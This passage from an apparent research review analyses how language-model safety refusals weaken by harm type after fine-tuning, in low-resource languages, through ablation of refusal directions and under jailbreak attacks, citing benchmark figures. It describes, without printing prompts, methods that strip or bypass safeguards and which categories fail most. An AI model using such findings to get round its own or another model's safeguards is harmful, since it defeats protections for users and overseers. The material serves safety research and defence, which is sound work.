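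Even if failure rates in the categories at 0% had barely risen, better training coverage would not necessarily be the reason. In the margin model, the overall rise from 9.2% to 17.1% corresponds to a drop of 0.38 in the margin. The same drop would raise a true failure rate of 1% to only 2.6%, but a rate of 10% to 18%. Equal damage would therefore raise the failure rate less in categories that started with a wider margin. Good training coverage might have widened the margin in those categories, but Hossain and colleagues don't report how many of WildGuard's training examples fell in each category.

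A classifier is a poor substitute for a chat model because its job is to label harmful requests, not refuse them. On a separate set of 20 harmful prompts, WildGuard refused 35% before fine-tuning and 5% afterward, when 90% of its outputs were neither refusals nor harmful answers. On the same test, Llama Guard 3 refused 5% before and 15% after. These figures don't measure how well either classifier would protect a chatbot after fine-tuning.

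### Does the new data resemble the safety data?

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that safeguards are weaker when the safety data closely resemble the data used for later fine-tuning. They suggest that such safeguards cover too narrow a range of material and are easily overwritten. To test this, they built chat models from the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, training them on ordinary conversations and on safety examples made from BeaverTails prompts. For each later fine-tuning dataset, they used the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose activations were most similar to it, the same number of the least similar, or a random selection.

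After training on 5,000 safety examples and then on Alpaca, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of HEx-PHI prompts if the safety examples were similar to Alpaca and 39.7% if they were dissimilar. Across both model sizes, both amounts of safety data and four fine-tuning datasets, similar safety data led to more harmful answers in 15 of 16 comparisons without an added defense. The effect is modest, and part of the gap in the larger model existed before fine-tuning, when the version trained on 5,000 similar examples gave 16.7% harmful answers and the version trained on dissimilar examples gave 10.3%.

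If similarity matters, different new tasks should weaken safeguards against different harm types. Medical training, for instance, might do the most damage to refusals of harmful medical requests. Hsiung and colleagues report only overall rates, so their results can't show whether this happens. Farn and colleagues' results give the idea little support, since the same three categories worsened most in Llama-3 after both medical and reasoning training.

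The experiment also varied the total amount of safety data, which tests emphasis more directly. The table shows the smaller model before and after training on Alpaca.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% |
| 1,000, random | 21.7% | 56.3% |
| 5,000, random | 6.7% | 41.3% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca erased the benefit of 1,000 safety examples but left much of the benefit of 7,774. On the probit scale, the three models with safety data lost 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4 units, in order of increasing safety data. The additional examples widened the model's initial margin but didn't reduce the damage. This is good evidence that more safety training leaves more refusals in place after fine-tuning. However, the results combine all harms, so they don't show that adding examples about fraud would specifically protect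 refusals of fraud.

### Lucky runs and incoherent answers

Chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effect of similarity. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, changing only the random seed moved one overall harmfulness score by 9 points. The same fine-tuned model also gave different results from one test to the next, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. One model, asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, scolded the user the first time and produced xenophobic abuse the second.

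The problem is worse for individual categories because each has few prompts. The results from Farn and colleagues are more reliable here than the WildGuard table because they use 30 prompts per category and three training runs.

Judge models can also misclassify a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct answer is a single letter. The model then also responded to many harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these responses unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although a single character gives no help with a harmful request. Hossain and colleagues used the same judge for WildGuard, so some of the successful attacks in their table may also be nonsense.

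The choice of test can reverse the result. After training on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. If fine-tuning affects harm types differently, a different mix of prompts would be enough to reverse the average effect.

A count of harmful answers also doesn't measure how harmful they are. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, training on Dolly made both a Llama and a Mistral model more compliant, but the answers to hate-speech requests became clearly more toxic in Mistral and changed little in Llama.

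### Repairs by harm type

Model merging averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

θ_merged = θ_original + λ(θ_tuned − θ_original)

With λ = 0.3, for example, the merged model keeps 30% of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. Farn and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one that worked best on the new task. For Llama-3 after medical training, merging cut the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 38.9% to 4.1% without lowering the model's score on medical questions. Qwen's rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.1%.

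Merging reduced harmful answers in most but not all categories, and the best merging method differed between the two models. Merging moves the weights back toward the original model, so it should restore whatever safeguards that model had, but a category that was weak before fine-tuning would probably remain weak.

Hossain and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during training. They used 38 harmful prompts to find the directions in WildGuard's activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts, then penalized changes to those directions. After fine-tuning, the overall attack success rate was 3.6%, lower than before. The 38 prompts covered violence, cybercrime, fraud, drugs and harassment but apparently not sexual content, yet harmful answers in the two sexual-content categories fell from six to two out of 26. One would expect this if different harms share part of a mechanism, but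 the counts are small. Physical harm was the only category that got worse, with one more harmful answer out of ten than before fine-tuning.

Another repair is to mix safety examples into the new training data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of safety examples matters. They added a few safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture. A scoring model then rated the harmfulness of the trained model's answers from 0 to 4.

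| Safety examples added | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.37 |
| 150, chosen at random | 1.48 |
| 150, balanced across harm types | 1.32 |
| 150, balanced and all refusals of harmful requests | 1.19 |

Balancing the harm types helped even with the same number of examples. Restricting the examples to refusals seemed to help further, but the uncertainty ranges of the last two scores overlap. The name Llama 2 7B refers to the version without chat training, so the added examples may have created refusals instead of preserving them. The approach also worked on Llama-3-Instruct, which already had safeguards. With 100 added examples, balanced refusals scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a random selection.

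Pham and colleagues report only the average across the 14 harm types in the test prompts, so the gain might come from harms that a random selection tends to miss or from better refusals in general. With 1,000 added examples, the advantage of balancing nearly disappeared (0.53 against 0.57), perhaps because a large random selection already includes enough examples of each harm type. More safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

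## Other languages: where refusals transfer and where they fail

The same model can refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another, even though the request is just as harmful. Languages receive different amounts of safety training, and changing the language also tests whether safeguards learned mainly in English still hold.

Researchers seldom know how many safety examples a model saw in each language, so they use the amount of available text as a proxy. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of it. Medium-resource languages, such as Greek and Thai, each make up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba, each make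 up less than 0.1%. These shares indicate how much pretraining text exists in each language, and using them to estimate safety training assumes that it follows the same pattern.

The team gave three chat models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages.

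However, not every model shows this gap. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 English requests from HarmBench, a test of harmful behavior, into versions in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases with labeled blanks, translated the resulting templates and filled the blanks in the new language. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the versions in other languages. Qwen3.5-27B averaged below 1% on both. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, giving harmful answers to 8.0% of the filled templates, compared with 5.3% in other languages.

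### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. To tell these failures apart, Aziz and colleagues first computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, using the same method as for refusal directions. Removing this direction from a middle layer reduced refusals in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with harmful topics.

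They then gave each request in the other languages a harm score, which measures how far its activations extend along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was often true even in languages where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and the low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

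An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 1.5, and in every language the scores of harmless and harmful requests each have a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, so the model refuses 7% of harmless requests and 93% of harmful ones. In another language, harmless requests still average 0 but harmful ones average only 1.5, so the model refuses 7% and 50%. Even in that language, a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one 86% of the time.

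The paper's title separates recognition from action too sharply. In the example, the signal is still detectable but half as strong. Better calibration can't fully make up for the weaker signal, because lowering the threshold to 0.75 would raise refusals of harmful requests to 77% but also refusals of harmless ones to 23%.

To test how much calibration helps, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' activations for high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier judged a request harmful and removed it otherwise. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests.

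| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Low-resource, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 48.0% |

Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7% on average, so the method didn't simply make the models refuse everything. With the method, Gemma refused harmful requests in low-resource languages nearly as often as in high-resource ones. In 94% of its remaining failures, the classifier had judged a harmful request harmless. In 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had detected the harm and the method had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. Llama's remaining failures were split about equally between these two problems. The cause of weak refusals in low-resource languages therefore differs between models.

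Llama-3.3-70B's results in the template study also suggest that its threshold for refusing varies by language. In Dutch, it gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of harmful requests but refused 27.8% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it gave harmful answers to 16.0% of harmful requests and refused only 0.3% of harmless ones. Its poor result in English resembles the one in Yoruba, since it refused only 0.7% of harmless English requests.

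### The dispute over refusal directions

If refusals in all languages depend on one mechanism, a refusal direction computed from any language should work in the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this with harmful requests in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). Removing the English direction made models comply much more often in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had almost the same effect, with compliance near or above 90%.

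The title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses. Yoruba was the clear exception. Before any intervention, the three models in the main comparison complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. The researchers tested directions from other languages on Yoruba but did not use it as a source language in their main experiments.

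*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The table shows the model's compliance after removing the direction computed from each source language.

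| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that it could hardly rise. To correct for this, Ivanova calculated the share of the possible increase that each removal achieved:

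Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English direction has a Δ of 0.81 on Bashkir requests, whereas the Bashkir direction has a Δ of only 0.01 on English ones. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safeguards don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63. Still, in this model, directions transfer better when they come from a language in which the model usually refuses.

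This doesn't mean that Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism. If the model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts has little to do with refusing. The procedure also discards harmful prompts when the model's first word is unlikely to begin a refusal, which would leave few usable examples in such a language. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can refuse in these languages through the same direction, but ordinary harmful requests rarely activate it strongly enough.

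Researchers also disagree about why refusals fail. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. Aziz and colleagues object that the requests remain separable along a single direction. Both can be right, because they describe separation differently. Ivanova used a silhouette score, which compares a prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. The score is near 1 for compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian and 0.046 for Bashkir. Two groups can overlap when all the thousands of dimensions count equally and still differ along the one direction that matters for refusal.

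The single-direction test may overstate how well a model recognizes harmful prompts. The harmful prompts in this dataset come from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so they differ in subject as well as harm. Matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by subject would make the test harder.

*Who Bridges Safety?*, by Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), offers further evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers identified neurons that contribute more to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, then traced "safety pathways" connecting these neurons across neighboring layers. Some pathways were common to English and another language. When the researchers disabled these common pathways in Qwen3-8B by setting them to their average activity on harmless prompts, the attack success rate in nine other languages rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disabling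 the same number of random pathways had no effect. Oddly, disabling all the safety pathways in each language, including the common ones, raised the rate less, to 82.7%. The common pathways matter, but the effect of disabling them may also depend on how this disrupts the rest of the network.

### Losses by harm type

Most multilingual results combine all types of harm. Neuwinger and colleagues break theirs down by type, but they pool the languages and give no separate English rate for each type. For most of their models, the results therefore show which types of harm have weak safeguards overall, but not which safeguards weaken in translation.

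Olmo gave no harmful answers to the original English requests, so its rate for every harm type started at 0%. For Olmo, the table therefore shows approximately how much the rate for each harm type rose after translation. For the other two models, it shows only the rate after translation.

| Harm type | Original requests | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 40 | 19.2% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
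| Misinformation | 34 | 17.0% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Chemical and biological | 28 | 14.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Illegal activities | 58 | 11.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| General harm | 21 | 9.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Harassment and bullying | 19 | 6.0% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Olmo lost about three times as much on cybercrime as on harassment. Translation could have weakened both safeguards equally if the cybercrime safeguard was already weaker in English. Suppose Olmo's true failure rates in English were 0.5% for cybercrime and 0.05% for harassment, both low enough to miss with so few requests. In the margin model, reducing both margins by 1.7 would produce failure rates of 19% and 6%, almost exactly the observed rates.

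The ranking also depends on the test. Neuwinger and colleagues built a second test set, in 44 languages, from 500 requests in WildGuard's training data that they had kept out of their own training experiments. On this set, crimes were the most vulnerable broad category in every model, and explicit content was generally the least vulnerable. In Olmo, the rates were 19.1% and 2.6%. On the HarmBench versions, "harm and misuse" was the most vulnerable category, excluding one that contained a single request.

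Part of this disagreement comes from the labels, which the researchers took from LinguaSafe, another multilingual safety test. LinguaSafe counts hacking as a crime but the misuse of code as "harm and misuse". Computer-related requests had high rates of harmful answers in both sets. For code misuse, Olmo's rate was 22.8% on the HarmBench versions and 30.0% on the WildGuard versions, although the latter came from only nine original requests. On the WildGuard versions, Olmo also gave harmful answers to 15.7% of requests about sex-related crimes but only 2.3% of requests for erotic content.

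The pattern loosely fits the emphasis hypothesis. Hate and harassment were common in the preference data that Kumar and colleagues filtered, while malware was rare. However, Olmo was trained on different data, and requests for malicious code may also be harder to recognize. Researchers could count the safety examples in Olmo's public training data by harm type and language and compare the counts with these losses.

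Refusals can fail in other languages even when the English safety training covers the same types of harm. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) used the same 14 harm types for training and testing. After English-only training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of test requests in English but 19.8% in Slovenian. This gap can't be explained by harm types missing from the English data. The published averages combine all 14 types, so they don't show where refusals transferred worst.

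### Weaker language ability and translation errors

A model that understands little Amharic could fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't understand it. Before any adjustment, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals in Amharic had essentially nothing to do with whether a request was harmful.

A model that fails to refuse may be confused and give an irrelevant answer, which Aziz and colleagues would count only as a missing refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues count an answer only if it is harmful. By that measure, Olmo gave harmful answers more often in Greek (24.4%) than in Amharic (7.8%), although Greek has more web text. Olmo may know Greek well enough to give a harmful answer but have too little Greek safety training to refuse. If so, the most dangerous languages would be those a model knows moderately well, and refusal rates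 alone would exaggerate the danger in the languages it knows least.

Language ability can't explain every gap. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese but only 10.0% in Thai, which has much less web text. Uneven safety training could explain why the rate was lower in Thai, though nobody measured it here. Miao and colleagues also argue that poor understanding isn't the only cause. They cite a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, since the two may differ in difficulty.

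Translation errors can also cause failures, because a model has no reason to refuse if the harmful word comes out as nonsense. Ivanova used machine translation and checked the results by drawing on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, but is not a native speaker of Bashkir or Tajik. Confidence in the translations was lowest for Bashkir, one of the two languages with the weakest refusals.

Neuwinger and colleagues had native or fluent speakers rate samples of their prompts in 11 languages. The prompts averaged 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, and raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. Greek and French scored lowest for naturalness, at 3.38 and 3.64, with one rater each. Olmo's rate of harmful answers was high in Greek but only 2.4% in French, so awkward wording alone doesn't predict failure.

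Tests that only translate English requests can miss local harms, even when the translations are good. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms with local groups, events or institutions, most models gave fewer harmful answers overall, but some of their failures occurred only with the local terms.

### What multilingual safety training restores

The strongest evidence for an effect of emphasis comes from varying the languages used in training. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two Llama models whose refusal direction others had removed. They used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with examples from different sets of languages. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language, which avoids some translation problems. The table shows attack success after this training across 12 European languages. The last column covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian,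 Lithuanian and Latvian, which the study treats as low-resource.

| Training data | Examples | 8B model | 70B model | 70B model, low-resource only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

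In the 70B model, English examples alone prevented most harmful answers, and training in all the languages prevented most of the rest. The paper reports that the balanced set of 12 languages worked best for both models, but in the 8B model that set did worse than English alone. The 70B model also saw 12 times as many examples in the balanced run as in the English run, so the benefit may come partly from the extra examples.

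A second experiment on the 8B model removes this problem by training on 2,889 examples from one language at a time. Safety data in a language did not always protect that language best. Attack success in Latvian was 8.1% after Latvian training and 6.2% after English training. English training also beat training in the language itself for Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, though it did worse for German, French, Czech and Slovenian. Latvian training left attack success in English at 35.0%.

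These results support shared safeguards over separate ones for each language. Safety examples seem to help most when the model understands their language well, or when they restore refusals it once learned in that language. But English-only training also reduced the share of answers in the user's own language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so some of the safety may have come from the model switching languages.

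Neuwinger and colleagues trained ordinary chat models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows the results on the HarmBench versions and GSM8K, a school math test.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
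| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The gains were nearly as large in 16 languages absent from the training data, which again suggests that languages share safeguards. Only Olmo became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. That increase may be overstated, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. All three models lost math ability, and the researchers suspect the fine-tuning was too aggressive.

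Training fewer weights might limit such side effects. Miao and colleagues updated only the safety pathways they had identified, less than 1% of a model's weights, and used English as the reference language. In Gemma-2-9B, average attack success fell from 3.8% to 0.2% on translated AdvBench requests and from 12.3% to 2.3% on MultiJail, another multilingual test. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the MultiJail rate only to 11.2%. The largest improvement was in Bengali, from 20.3% to 4.1%. Both tests consist of harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the model also began to refuse harmless questions in Bengali.

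## Adversarial prompts: differences between harm types

Adversarial prompts target a model's safeguards, unlike rounding errors, ordinary fine-tuning and translation. Several teams have compared how well safeguards against different types of harm withstand these prompts. None counted the training examples for each harm type, so they could only infer that training emphasis caused the differences they found.

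### The MLCommons benchmark

The most detailed comparison comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 harm types. The models received each request first as written and then in versions disguised with known attacks, and an automated judge labeled the answers. The team keeps the attacks private and reports results for 11 of the attacks.

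The table orders the harm types by how often the models gave unsafe answers without an attack. The odds ratios are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Harm type | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.1 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.2 | 5.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.6 | 3.2 |
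| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.6 | 2.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.6 | 2.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.3 | 1.9 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.6 | 1.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +2.0 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.1 | 1.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.9 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.6 | 0.84 |

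For child sexual exploitation, the odds of an unsafe answer rose from 0.055 (5.21/94.79) without an attack to 0.173 (14.78/85.22) under attack, a ratio of 3.2. For sexual content, the odds fell from 0.255 to 0.215, a ratio of 0.84, so the models were slightly safer under attack.

Adversarial prompts increased unsafe answers most in the best-guarded harm types, though these types remained slightly safer than the rest. In the four types at the top of the table, unsafe answers rose from an average of 4.4% to 16.5%. In the other seven, they rose from 14.9% to 19.9%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3.

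In the margin model, the margin for violent crimes fell by about 1.2, from 2.2 to 1.0, while the margin for hate fell by 0.15. Equal damage to one shared safeguard would not produce such different drops. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks disguise requests so that models no longer recognize them. In the earlier formula for a refusal's margin, ah − t, a disguise would reduce the harm signal h to a similar low level for every harm type, so the types with the strongest signals would lose the most margin.

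The exact ratios are uncertain. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers out of 192, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.5%. Even at 4.5%, the odds ratio would be about 4, higher than for most other harm types.

The choice of requests may also have narrowed the differences. Maple and colleagues first tested a larger pool of requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. Among these, they favored requests that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 per harm type. The selected requests may therefore be more alike in difficulty than typical requests about violence and privacy.

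The averages also combine very different models. Unsafe answers rose by about 21 points in the three smaller models, whereas three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Given the overall rise of 7.6 points, this implies that the five larger models hardly changed on average. MLCommons withholds each model's results by harm type, so the pattern in the table may mainly reflect the three smaller models.

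### The computation an attacker needs

An attack success rate does not distinguish a model that complies on the first attempt from one that complies on the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured the attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A model with N weights needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so a model with 4 billion weights uses about 2 trillion to write a 250-token answer. They added up the operations used by the model under attack, any second model that helped the attacker, and the judge.

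Their main measure is the average computation used per request by the time half of the requests have received a harmful answer. A higher number means a more robust model. They also calculate average efficiency, the success an attacker gains per unit of computation.

One study tested the effect of safety training by comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version that received additional reinforcement learning for safety. Both models faced three families of attacks, with up to ten attempts allowed on each of the 200 requests in HarmBench.

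| Attack family | Success, Qwen3-4B | Success, SafeRL | Trillions of operations to reach half, Qwen3-4B | Same, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Search using the model's weights | 36% | 67% | never reached | 189.0 |

The additional training helped against the first two families but made the model much weaker against the third. The same happened on a second test, JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that SafeRL was trained on attacks in natural language, whereas the third family often produces unusual strings of text. This could explain why the training didn't help against such attacks, but not why it weakened the model against them.

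The results by harm type cover only the template attacks. In SafeRL, harassment and bullying took about five times as much computation to attack as cybercrime. In JailbreakBench, the computation required varied about threefold across the ten categories, with privacy the easiest to attack and expert advice the hardest.

On HarmBench, the safety training brought the largest gains in harassment, misinformation and general harm. Attacks in the cybercrime and illegal activities categories became more efficient than against the original model. The paper is inconsistent about which third category got worse. The text lists chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but a chart caption lists misinformation, which the text puts among the largest gains. On JailbreakBench, attacks became more efficient for malware, fraud, privacy and government decision-making. The two tests share some requests, so their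 similar results for computer crime are not fully independent.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the uneven protection to unbalanced training data and cite the SORRY-Bench audit. But that audit counted test prompts rather than training data, and system intrusion was one of the most common subjects. If training data had the same balance, cybercrime should have been among the better-protected categories.

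The requests may matter more. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated HarmBench's requests into other languages, Olmo also did best on harassment and worst on cybercrime. Olmo comes from a different developer, so either both developers neglected cybercrime or HarmBench's cybercrime requests are harder to refuse.

### Attacks under different system prompts

A model's protection against one type of harm can look strong in its default setup and fail in another. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, the text that sets up a chatbot. They used the default setup and five personality descriptions, none of them written to affect safety.

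One study compared harm types by running a single attack on Llama-2-7B with 520 requests from AdvBench. The attack succeeded on 1.5% of requests in the default setup and on 7.5% to 53.9% in the setups with personality descriptions. The requests that the model resisted in all six setups included 67% of those about terrorism and 60% of those about endangering children, but only 12% of those about malicious software.

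The terrorism and child endangerment groups have only 12 and 10 requests, compared with 162 for malicious software. The 95% intervals are about 35% to 90% for terrorism, 26% to 88% for child endangerment and 7% to 18% for malicious software. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two small groups and malicious software, but the two small groups can't be ranked against each other.

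Park and colleagues' main experiments used 50 of the AdvBench requests. None succeeded without an attack in any setup, so the differences under attack appear to reflect how much robustness was lost rather than different starting levels. But a success rate of zero can hide differences in how easily refusals break, just as Llama-3's perfect score on fraud did before fine-tuning.

The researchers conclude that harm types involving direct threats to life are the most resistant to attack, and suggest that safety training may have protected them more strongly. They did not examine the training data, and the result comes from one attack on one model released in 2023. The ranking also differs from the one for SafeRL, in which harassment was the hardest category to attack, ahead of chemical and biological weapons. But in both studies, it was comparatively easy to get help with computer crime.

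### Gaps between the best and worst categories

Differences between categories are common across models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 models. The gap between a model's best and worst category scores on a single test averaged 47.0 points in tests of resistance to jailbreaks and 16.8 points in tests of safety alignment, which mostly present harmful material without a jailbreak.

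The categories in the jailbreak tests are styles of attack rather than harm types, so the 47-point figure means that a model that resists one style may fail badly against another. Maple and colleagues' results varied more by style than by harm type. On average, the strongest style drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and several weaker ones 12% to 15%, while the rates for the 11 harm types all fell between 14.8% and 22.7%.

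The 16.8-point figure is closer to a comparison of harm types, but it overstates the differences because chance tends to raise the highest category score and lower the lowest. One of the safety tests has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 40 in each. On a test that size, a model with a true accuracy of 95% in every category would still show a gap of about 12 points between its best and worst categories by chance.

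Some models have gaps between categories that are too large to dismiss. On a test with 754 prompts in five categories, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in the other three. Its successor had smaller gaps.

Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples without learning the general rule. On this view, models refuse familiar risks and fail on unfamiliar ones. This resembles the emphasis hypothesis, but the researchers didn't check whether the weak categories were rare in any model's training data.

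### Severity as an explanation

The usual explanation for these differences is that developers train hardest against the most severe harms. Some evidence suggests that concentrated effort makes jailbreaks harder to find. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the time experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Separate classifiers may account for part of this increase, and the institute still found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

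The severity of a harm predicts fairly well how often models answer unsafely before any attack. In the MLCommons results, violent crimes, weapons and child sexual exploitation had the lowest initial rates of unsafe answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that models declined about 95% of prompts about violent crimes, 92% about sex-related crimes and 91% about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of those asking for specialized advice, which developers might not train models to refuse.

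In an exception from the same study, versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only 50% of prompts about indiscriminate weapons, though they declined every prompt in several other severe categories. Each model received about 200 prompts spread over 14 categories, so the 50% figure probably rests on few answers. It also excludes requests that the service blocked before the model could answer. If these included the most obvious weapons requests, only the more ambiguous ones would have reached the model.

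The severity of a harm is a poor predictor of how much an attack weakens the safeguard against it. In the MLCommons test, the safeguards against violent crimes and weapons weakened the most, although they should have weakened the least if heavier training made safeguards harder to damage. The results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which heavier training gives a safeguard a high starting level and part of that advantage survives an attack.

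#### Easier to recognize

Severe harms may instead be easier to recognize, because requests tend to name them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested AI assistants that process images and sound. Most models gave unsafe answers less often than average about physical and financial harm, and more often about privacy and psychological harm. MiniCPM-o 4.5's rate of unsafe answers was 9.2 points below its average for physical harm and 8.4 points above it for psychological harm. Severity could explain the low rate for physical harm, but it doesn't obviously explain why the models handled financial harm better than psychological harm.

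The MLCommons attacks are a better test because they disguise a request without changing its content. The lead of the four best-guarded harm types shrank by about two thirds under these attacks, which suggests that most of it depended on the models recognizing plainly worded requests.

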